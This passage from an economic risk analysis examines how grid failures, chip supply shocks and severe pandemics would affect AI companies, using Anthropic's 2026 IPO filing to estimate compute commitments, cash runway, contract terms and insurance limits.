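The Texas freeze is a better test of fuel supply, because severe cold stopped gas wells as well as power stations across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, almost half the state grid's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. Estimates of the damage to the Texas economy range from $80 billion to $130 billion.

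Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, partly because wells froze. The grid operator also cut power to customers to prevent a total collapse, which disabled some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023) conclude that the disaster had several causes and that unaddressed risks in fuel supply chains were a major one. An AI campus with its own gas turbines would have been exposed to the same shortage.

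Most data centers in Texas kept running during Storm Uri. Digital Realty lost grid power for 10 to 14 hours at a time at some Houston sites. Its fuel deliveries were nearly late because local suppliers had no electricity to pump diesel into trucks and ice closed highways from Louisiana. TRG Datacenters' *100% Uptime During Storm Uri* describes running a Houston site on generators from February 14 to 19. But DCD reports that the healthcare company Availity lost its data center for 11 hours, and that Austin's city data center also went down. More data centers may have come close to failing than is publicly known, since one manager told DCD that nobody wants to admit how little fuel they had left.

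Chip factories fared much worse. They use too much electricity to run fully on backup power. A wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers make chips, takes about three months to go through many hundreds of steps, and a sudden stop can ruin every wafer in progress. In 2018, a 30-minute power failure at a Samsung plant in South Korea cost about $45 million, according to KED Global.

Samsung had some warning before it shut its Austin plant in 2021, but the shutdown still affected 71,000 wafers and cost the company $270 million to $360 million, according to DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m, Pyeongtaek fab expansion coming soon*. The plant needed more than a month to return to full capacity. TrendForce estimated that it made nearly 5% of the world's chips on wafers of the larger standard size (cited in Clarke, *Qualcomm, Tesla, Renesas hit by Samsung’s Texan winter*). NXP,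 which makes chips for cars, shut two Austin factories on February 15. Staff could not safely return until February 27, and production did not begin to resume until March 11 (NXP, 2021).

A blackout of a few days can therefore stop chip production for weeks, even if AI services keep running. The Austin plants did not make advanced AI chips, but the factories that do are just as sensitive to power loss.

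#### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, protection systems disconnected power stations, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Spain lost about 15,000 MW of generation, equal to around 60% of the power it was using. Grid operators restored most of the supply by early the next morning.

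During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, large data centers generally switched to generators and kept working. Many of their customers could not reach them, because home routers had no power and the batteries at mobile phone masts ran out within hours. Internet traffic fell by up to about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal compared with the previous week. An AI company whose data center keeps running through a blackout can still serve customers elsewhere, but it earns little from those in the same region.

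#### Data centers that leave the grid together

In northern Virginia, data centers' backup systems have become a danger to the grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, equipment on a 230,000-volt line failed. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centers drawing about 1,500 MW then dropped off the grid at once, although the utility had not disconnected them.

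NERC traced most of the loss to a control setting in the data centers. At some sites, the controls count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until someone manually reconnects it to the grid. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Each site had protected its own computers, but grid operators had not expected so many sites to disconnect at once.

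A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup power after a line failed in northern Virginia. The loss of load raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second wave of sites to disconnect. Demand across PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, fell by 3,779 MW, or 3.8%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. This was a mild version of what happened in Spain, where rising voltage also caused equipment to disconnect.

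Data center owners have little reason to make their equipment less sensitive. POWER Magazine points out that switching to batteries costs them almost nothing, while a rack crash can cost a great deal. Companies also reuse designs across sites, so their equipment tends to respond the same way. An attacker who caused several small faults in an area with many data centers might trigger a much larger disturbance.

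#### NERC's warnings in 2026

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about the loads that data centers place on the grid. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven non-mandatory steps for grid companies, including improving computer models of data centers and installing devices that record how data centers behave during faults. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expects requirements for data centers to stay connected through minor faults to follow in 2027.

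NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed for the winter of 2026–27 but classed none as high risk (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that pipeline and transmission limits could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England during extreme weather. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the grid ran "very close to the edge", according to *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026).

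During that storm, Wright allowed grid operators in Texas and the eastern United States to tell data centers to use their own generators. Households benefit from such orders, but the data centers burn fuel they might need later. In a longer emergency, an AI company could lose grid power while its neighbors still had it.

### The chip supply chain

Adding computing capacity requires many more companies than running it does. The table lists the main stages for an advanced AI chip.

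| Stage | Main suppliers | Why they are hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | A new design takes years, and customers write software for existing chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | No other company sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | A new factory takes years to build and make reliable |
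| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | They make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few others, mostly in Taiwan | Joining processors to memory needs specialized production lines |
| Materials | Many, including helium from the United States and Qatar | Factories need very high purity and hold limited stocks |
| Power equipment | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and others | Buyers often wait two years or more for a large transformer |

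A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes the chips in its own factories. Lithography machines project the circuit patterns onto wafers one layer at a time. Packaging then places the finished processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors from sitting idle. Other companies build the chips into servers, and the data center's owner needs transformers and switches to power the servers.

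The production stage with the least capacity limits the output of finished chips. If TSMC can make a million processors but package only 600,000, it can finish only 600,000. A second source helps only if it covers every scarce stage. TSMC began making some of Nvidia's most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

Inventory and work in progress delay the effect of a supply failure. If fabrication in Taiwan stopped, packaging plants and server makers would still have chips to work on for weeks or months. AI companies' revenue would change little at first, but investors would know within hours that later deliveries were in doubt, and the companies' share prices could fall immediately.

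#### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The last big chip shortage began in spring 2020, when carmakers expected a long slump and canceled chip orders. People working from home were buying laptops and games consoles, so chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the chip factories were full.

Several disruptions made the shortage worse in 2021. The Texas freeze stopped the Austin plants, a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Japan in March, and COVID-19 closures interrupted packaging in Malaysia. Worried buyers ordered more than they needed, which lengthened waits for chips and made real demand hard to judge. The US Commerce Department found that manufacturers' typical stock of important chips had dropped from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021.

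Chip buyers bore most of the cost of the shortage. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost $210 billion in sales in 2021 because they could not build 7.7 million vehicles. Most of the missing chips were cheap, but carmakers could not finish a car that lacked even a one-dollar chip. Chipmakers gained from higher prices and full factories, and worldwide chip sales rose 26% that year to about $556 billion. Some carmakers also did well. General Motors sold fewer vehicles in 2021 than in 2020 but reported a record operating profit because it could charge more for each one.

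The shortage eased unevenly. Memory makers had too much stock by late 2022, while some carmakers still lacked parts in 2023. By then the AI boom had created a new shortage of Nvidia's processors, and packaging was one of the main limits on supply. The earlier shortage lasted about three years, even though no major factory was permanently lost. A disaster that destroyed factories in Taiwan would probably cause a longer one, because the replacement machines already have long waiting lists.

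#### Supply in 2026

AI companies entered 2026 with little spare capacity in their supply chain. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Memory makers had shifted capacity to AI products, which made ordinary memory scarce and more expensive for phone and computer makers too.

Data centers also face a global shortage of generators, transformers, switches and uninterruptible power supplies, according to Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk. Some owners have bought used equipment or turned to suppliers with no record in data centers, and the Uptime Institute believes these substitutes have contributed to several failures. The shortage can therefore make existing sites less reliable as well as slow new construction. Donnellan and colleagues also found that the share of operators whose managers are very concerned about supply chain disruption rose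 by eight percentage points from 2025 to 2026.

The war with Iran also caused a shortage of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers evenly during production and to find leaks. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas and ships through the Strait of Hormuz. In March 2026, Qatar's state energy company stopped producing liquefied natural gas after Iranian attacks on its plants, and this interrupted the helium supply. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so factories can't stockpile years' worth of it. They can recycle some, and they can usually outbid other users because helium is a tiny part of the cost of an AI chip.

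Energy is a larger weakness for Taiwan. The island imports more than 95% of its energy and makes nearly half its electricity from liquefied gas, about a third of which came from Qatar before the war. It stores only enough gas for about 11 days of normal use, so it depends on steady shipments. Higher gas prices would cost TSMC little compared with the value of its chips. Power rationing would do much more damage, as the power cuts at the Austin plants showed.

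Despite these strains, data center construction in the United States was still expanding rapidly in November 2026, according to Skinner. The war is evidence that the supply chain can keep working through higher prices and a partial loss of materials, but it does not show how well the chain would work without TSMC.

### Running old chips when new ones stop arriving

Existing chips could keep working for years if the supply of new ones stopped, as long as they had power and repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults unexpectedly interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Most of the faults involved hardware. Engineers could fix or work around many of them without a new chip, but repairs required spare cables, fans and memory, and staff to install them.

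If 5% to 10% of a company's chips failed permanently each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have 81% to 90% of them after two years. That loss would be manageable for a company that only wanted to serve its present customers, but an AI company's investors usually expect much more than that.

#### The loss to a company priced for growth

Under the earlier valuation formula, a company with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5% is worth 33.3 times its free cash flow next year (C). Suppose a lack of chips keeps its cash flow flat for two years, after which it grows at 5% again. The company's value drops 9% to 30.4C, even though it has lost no customers or equipment.

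A younger company can lose more. If it expects no free cash flow until it has finished building, a two-year delay postpones all of that cash flow and cuts the company's value by 14%. Investors may also decide that the supply chain has become permanently less safe and raise the discount rate. During the delay, customers might learn to manage with smaller models or switch to a rival with more chips.

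#### The gain to owners of installed chips

A chip normally loses value quickly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Suppose a chip lasts five years and earns $20,000 after running costs in its first year, and competition from newer chips cuts its earnings by 30% a year. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth about $46,600. If new deliveries stop for two years, its earnings might stay at $20,000 through the third year before starting to fall. The chip is then worth about $68,500, or 47% more.

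Something similar happened to used cars during the chip shortage. Americans who could not buy a new car competed for used ones, and prices for those rose by about 40% in the year to January 2022.

Higher prices can make up for lost growth. If the company in the valuation example has revenue of 10C and fixed costs of 9C, it would have to charge about 17% more during the two flat years to cancel the 9% loss. This works only if the company owns its chips or rents them on long contracts at fixed prices. If it rents chips at the market rate, their owners will collect most of the extra revenue. Shares in Alphabet, which owns large numbers of chips that it designed itself, would therefore protect Google DeepMind's staff better than shares in a developer that rents most of its computing.

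The gain also requires customers who can pay and electricity to run the chips. A fire at a single packaging plant would affect neither, so owners of installed chips could come out ahead. An attack that blacked out a region or caused a deep recession could make chips scarce but worthless to their owners.

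## What company filings, contracts and insurance reveal

A company that rents its chips usually has to pay for them even when customers stop buying. Whether it could survive a misuse catastrophe therefore depends on its contracts, cash and insurance. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe these in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026, and amended it three times in November.

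### What risk factors are for

SEC rules require every prospectus to have a section on risk factors, the main things that could make the investment lose money. Companies don't have to estimate how likely any of them is. Investors who lose money can sue a company that left out something important, while an extra warning does the company almost no harm. Lawyers therefore include nearly every danger they can think of, so a warning is weak evidence that the event is likely.

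Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of its IPO filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). These lists can still miss real dangers. The finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that fewer than 21% of the annual reports American companies filed in 2018 mentioned pandemics or anything related to them.

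Warnings about events that have already happened are more informative, because regulators can penalize a company for describing those events as only possible. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of its users' data as hypothetical although it knew of a real case.

### What Anthropic tells investors

#### Biology and cyberattacks

Anthropic writes in its SEC filing that its best models have shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to make chemical, biological or other weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them.

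Anthropic says criminals have already used AI to find security flaws, write malicious software and avoid detection. It lists attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its own models. It also warns that other kinds of misuse, such as those involving biology, could do "even greater harm" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic gives no probability for these harms in its filing. The passage on extinction refers to "concerns" among its own staff and others, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the danger so that Anthropic will look like a normal company. Chakravorti objects that the filing presents every harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic.

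The main risks to shareholders that Anthropic links to a severe AI incident are lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). These would follow if people blamed the company. A pandemic or blackout could also damage its business even if nobody blamed the company, and its contracts are a better guide to that kind of loss. Anthropic also warns investors that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position.

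#### Suppliers, disasters and power

Much of Anthropic's computing capacity depends on a few chip and memory makers, most of them in East Asia, as Joseph Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That would make it less dependent on cloud companies, but it would have to find electricity and backup generators itself.

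Large companies tend to describe the risks of pandemics, natural disasters and power failures in standard wording that changes little from year to year. Amazon's annual reports, for example, list disasters, public health crises, armed conflict and energy shortages among the events that could disrupt its business, and warn that its insurance may not cover a major interruption. Such a list doesn't show how much the company could lose in sales.

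### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's announced compute commitments added up to a little over $180 billion in September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Its filings showed that the true total was several times as large, which was news even to people who had followed the company closely.

| Amount | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Future cloud computing purchases |
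| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | The same purchases plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All computing and infrastructure commitments |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | All purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing |

The October figures come from Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Others got different totals from the same filing. The headline of Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $441 billion, Forlini's headline gives $567 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. These writers seem to have added up different groups of contracts. The later totals are higher partly because the November amendments updated the accounts from June to September.

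The $900.9 billion figure is the best to use because it is the newest and broadest, but it is incomplete. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic left a further purchase of Google's chips out of its table of commitments. Anthropic expects those chips to cost $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031, which would take the total above $1 trillion.

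EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

#### Minimum payments

Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
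|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it; otherwise pays any difference |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |

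Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. The cloud companies receive the money only as they deliver capacity, and Microsoft has said some of the chips it rents from others are arriving late. A supply failure could therefore reduce Anthropic's bills as well as its growth.

#### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion in revenue, about 80% of it from businesses that pay based on usage. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the following quarter's rate.

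The company has tried to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimums in return for lower prices. Usage-based pricing can also help in a disaster. If a pandemic made employers rely more on AI, revenue would rise immediately, without the company having to renegotiate contracts.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. This gives it a margin for ordinary disappointments but protects it less against a catastrophe, which could push revenue far below any scenario based on normal business.

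### The suppliers' side of the contracts

Minimum payments move the risk of weak demand from cloud companies to AI developers, but leave the cloud companies with the risk that a developer goes bankrupt. Filings from SpaceX, CoreWeave and Amazon show three versions of this exposure.

SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If demand collapsed, Anthropic could give notice at once and save about $3.75 billion over the next six months. If a disaster made chips scarce, SpaceX could end the deal and use the chips for xAI or sell the capacity at a higher price.

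CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic of about $6.8 billion in a press release, but by mid-July none of its SEC filings that year had mentioned Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. CoreWeave's 2025 listing prospectus shows that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts and 62% from Microsoft alone. Committed contracts protect CoreWeave in a short slump, but in a long one the failure of a single large customer could leave it unable to repay the money it borrowed to buy chips.

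Amazon has much more room for error. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion is about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud customers had committed to at the end of September. Losing it would hurt Amazon, but the company also earns money from shopping and advertising, and it could rent the capacity to other customers.

### How long the cash would last

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, of which $95.6 billion was cash and $36.3 billion was short-term investments. It had a net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes to revaluing notes that convert into shares, but its cash flow in that period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

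Suppose a pandemic had halved Anthropic's revenue for six months from October 1. In the previous quarter, the company had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies about $5.2 billion a quarter in other costs, mainly staff. Assume that these other costs continue, that the $70.7 billion due within 12 months is spread evenly over the year, and that Anthropic must pay all of it.

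Over six months, Anthropic would take in $17.0 billion and pay out $45.8 billion, so its cash would fall by about $29 billion, to $103 billion. Even if it took in nothing, it would have $86 billion left. A shock of this length would not bankrupt the company, provided its banks and the financial system kept working.

The danger comes after the first year, when monthly payments would rise from $5.9 billion to an average of $9.8 billion from October 2027 to the end of 2030, assuming they are also spread evenly. The next table shows how long the cash would last. Its final column adds the roughly $91.6 billion, before fees, that Anthropic raised in November by selling 1.103 billion new shares.

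| Case | Cash after six months, without the listing | Months until cash runs out, without the listing | Months until cash runs out, with the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, but revenue stops growing | $120 billion | 30 | 46 |
| Revenue halves for six months, then returns to its old level | $103 billion | 28 | 43 |
| Revenue halves and stays there | $103 billion | 21 | 31 |
| Revenue halves for six months, and so do compute payments | $121 billion | 31 | 46 |
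| Revenue halves for six months, and suppliers agree to keep payments at the first year's rate | $103 billion | 58 | 104 |

The six-month shock would make the company run out of money only about three months sooner. The company could survive a catastrophe that interrupted its growth, but if growth ended, it could use up even the money from the listing within four years. From late 2027 it would need revenue of about $138 billion a year to cover its costs, roughly twice its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter alone, so two more quarters like it would be enough if other costs didn't rise.

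The assumptions are pessimistic in some ways. If only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft were unavoidable, at their average rate, the six-month shock would use about $11 billion instead of $29 billion. The table also leaves out $14.8 billion in unused credit and a separate $26 billion share placement planned for November. But creditors would act before the cash ran out, and investors would anticipate the problem, so the share price could collapse a year or more earlier.

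Cape Fear Advisors cite reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. If its revenue had halved for six months while its costs stayed the same, that loss would have grown by $3.3 billion, or about 16%. The main danger for such a company is that investors stop financing its losses, which they could do even if its revenue did not fall.

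### How contract terms change the result

#### Events beyond a party's control

Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from keeping a promise that an event beyond its control, such as a war, epidemic or natural disaster, has made impossible to keep. The clause usually helps the party that has to deliver something. A company whose customers have stopped buying can normally still pay its bills, so courts rarely accept weak demand as an excuse, and many contracts state that the clause doesn't cover payments.

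An AI developer might therefore get no relief from its compute bills in a pandemic that halved its revenue while every data center kept running. After an attack on the grid, its cloud suppliers might be unable to deliver computing capacity, and customers don't usually owe money for capacity they never received. The developer's compute bills would then fall along with its revenue, as in the table's fourth case, so the attack could drain its cash more slowly than the pandemic.

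A force majeure clause can also keep a customer locked into a contract. If the clause excuses Amazon from delivering during an outage, the outage is probably not a breach, so Anthropic could not use it to cancel the rest of its minimum commitment.

#### Cross-default

Under a cross-default clause, a company that fails to meet one contract counts as having failed to meet others. Lenders use these clauses so that they don't have to wait while a struggling borrower pays other creditors first. If a developer misses a payment on one chip lease, a bank with such a clause can demand early repayment of its loan. Repaying the bank could use up the developer's cash and cause it to miss payments to other suppliers.

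This could be dangerous for a company with long commitments. In the example, Anthropic would still owe about $865 billion over the years following the six-month shock. If creditors could demand even one eighth of that at once, the bill would exceed the $103 billion the company had left without the listing. In practice they could rarely claim so much, because a cloud company that stops supplying one customer can often reduce its loss by renting the capacity to another.

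Creditors are also sometimes lenient. CoreWeave broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan in 2024 without missing any payments, and its lenders waived the breaches. They did so during a boom in demand for its chips. Lenders might be less patient if nobody knew what the chips would be worth in a year.

Anthropic leases some of its chips from a company created to buy Google's chips with up to $34.5 billion of borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* says the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers missed payments up to a fixed maximum. These terms make a default less likely to harm the lenders, but they don't protect Anthropic's shareholders, who are still paid last.

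#### Renegotiation and suppliers who own shares

The most valuable concession would be a delay in future expansion, as the table's last case shows. If suppliers let Anthropic keep its payments at the first year's rate, the cash from before the listing would last 58 months instead of 28. Suppliers would have a reason to agree if they had not yet built the capacity or could easily sell it to someone else. If demand from all AI developers fell at once, suppliers would also be short of money and might insist on full payment.

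Amazon and Google have an extra reason to be flexible because each owns around a seventh of Anthropic. The value of this stake also affects Amazon's results. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic stock.

These stakes give their owners only limited reason to be generous. If Amazon forgives a dollar that Anthropic owes, it gets back at most about 15 cents through its shares, and other shareholders gain the rest. A concession makes financial sense mainly if it keeps Anthropic in business to pay the remaining tens of billions of dollars.

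Financial help could also be expensive for employees. Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after the listing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon now receives common stock in return for any money Anthropic draws. If new shares were issued at a low price, existing owners, including employees, would own a smaller part of the company. For example, if the number of shares rose by a quarter, someone who had owned 1% would own 0.8%.

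### What insurance would cover

Business interruption insurance replaces income a company loses while it cannot operate. It is usually part of a property policy and starts paying after a waiting period, up to a limit. A typical policy covers income lost because a data center burns down, but not income lost because demand falls with the building unharmed. Some policies also cover income lost because of damage at a named supplier, which matters to an AI developer that owns few data centers.

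#### Disease

Most business interruption policies require physical loss or damage. When COVID-19 closed American businesses in 2020, courts mostly decided that a virus does not physically damage a building. Many policies also explicitly excluded viruses, using wording that insurers introduced after the 2003 SARS outbreak. British businesses did better because some of their policies covered disease without requiring damage, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in favor of many of these policyholders in 2021.

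An AI company would have trouble claiming even under a policy that covered disease. Its staff could work from home, so it would keep operating, and its losses would come from customers with less money to spend.

#### War and large cyber events

Insurers exclude war because it can damage many policyholders at once, but it is hard to decide whether a cyberattack counts as war. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, the 2017 Russian cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the war exclusion in Merck's property policies did not apply.

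Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, now requires standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the electricity grid, telephone networks or the wider internet, whoever causes them. An AI company might therefore have no cover for a criminal group's attack on a power grid, even if the exclusion for state-backed attacks doesn't apply.

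#### Limits on what insurers can pay

A policy can also be far too small. If Anthropic's revenue halved for six months, it would lose about $17 billion in sales. A cyber policy with a $1 billion limit would be very large, yet it would replace less than 6% of that. Cyber insurance premiums worldwide totaled only about $15 billion in 2024.

Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn each year and premiums from the rest pay for the damage. This fails when most customers claim at once. In 2020 an American insurers' association estimated that businesses with 100 or fewer employees were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month, while all US home, car and business insurers held about $800 billion in capital. The association had an interest in arguing against paying those claims, but even its lower estimate implies that covering those losses in full would have used up the capital in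 just over three months.

Anthropic gives investors a similar warning about its own technology. Nolan reports that the company says no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise, according to EconoTimes.

This warning mainly concerns claims others might bring against the company. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that some of Anthropic's indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) have no upper limit. Its insurance also did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and publishers, which was far smaller than the losses a pandemic could cause.

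Insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). After a misuse catastrophe, AI companies' customers might also have no cover, and they would then have less money to spend on AI when developers most needed the revenue.

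## Scenario studies of a far deadlier pandemic

Anthropic has enough cash to survive six months of halved revenue if banks, power stations and networks keep working, but they might not in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. COVID-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people, or 0.25% of humanity, by the end of 2022, according to *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023). The pandemic considered here would kill 80 to 160 million people, or 1% to 2% of humanity, within about 18 months. Many of the dead would be of working age, as in 1918, and at the peak at least one worker in ten would be absent for several weeks.

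Researchers study such cases partly because AI may make a deliberate attack more likely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The median estimates of 11 reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures are very uncertain. The epidemics in Righetti's model typically kill about 2.5 million people, so a pandemic that killed 100 million would be an extreme case. Some evidence suggests that AI helps attackers less than people fear. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial with 153 novices in which models from mid-2025 gave no significant help with laboratory tasks, though models have improved greatly since then. Axios' *A convergence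 of biological risks* reports that experts still disagree about how large the danger is and that AI could also strengthen defenses.

### Economic models of severe pandemics

#### McKibbin and Sidorenko

The model that comes closest to this death toll dates from 2006. McKibbin and Sidorenko (2007), in *The Global Costs of an Influenza Pandemic*, explain how it works. It divides the world into 20 countries and regions, each with six industries, and links them through trade and investment. A pandemic then changes four things:

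- Illness, death and caring for relatives reduce the number of people at work.
- The cost of doing business rises, especially in services.
- Consumers avoid services that bring them close to other people.
- Investors demand a higher return from countries that look less able to cope.

McKibbin and Sidorenko set these changes for the United States and then scaled them for other countries, using measures such as air traffic, population density and health spending. *Global Macroeconomic Consequences of Pandemic Influenza* (McKibbin and Sidorenko, 2012) assumes that 30% of Americans fall ill. In the worst scenario, "ultra", 2.3% of them die. The table shows the loss of output in the first year.

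| Scenario | Deaths worldwide | United States | Taiwan | Japan | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.4 million | −0.6% | −0.8% | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| Moderate | 14 million | −1.4% | −2.9% | −3.3% | −7.3% |
| Severe | 71 million | −3.0% | −7.1% | −8.3% | −19.3% |
| Ultra | 142 million | −5.5% | −13.8% | −15.8% | −37.8% |

In McKibbin and Sidorenko's ultra scenario, world output falls by 12.6%. The United States does better than most countries because fewer of its people die and frightened investors move their money there. This might reassure American owners of AI shares. McKibbin and Sidorenko also find that share prices fall only modestly, because the economy recovers quickly and interest rates drop.

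The valuation formula gives a similar result. If a company with revenue of 10C and fixed costs of 9C lost 5.5% of its revenue for one year before revenue recovered fully, its value would fall by only about 1.5%.

The quick recovery is an assumption. In the two deadliest scenarios, absence through illness is set to halve within a year and end in the second year. Shares could do much worse, judging by the 1918 pandemic. Barro and colleagues estimated that a death rate of 2.1%, close to that of the ultra scenario, lowered the real return on shares by 28 percentage points, although that estimate is very uncertain. The model also groups restaurants, banks and software companies into a single services industry, so it cannot show whether AI companies would do better than the rest.

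#### The Cambridge scenario

*São Paulo Virus Pandemic Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a fictional influenza that infects 43% of humanity and kills 19 to 25 million people. The team estimated how many workers would be absent each week in 19 regions. They entered these estimates into a model of the world economy, along with a 2% to 4% fall in consumer spending, a larger fall in tourism, a small initial drop in share prices and a rise in government spending.

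In the standard version, the world loses $7 trillion of output over five years, equal to 12% of one year's output. A poor government response adds $3 trillion to the loss, and a late, weak vaccine adds $7 trillion. Together they add $16 trillion, which is $6 trillion more than the sum of their separate effects, and bring the total loss to $23 trillion, or 40% of a year's output.

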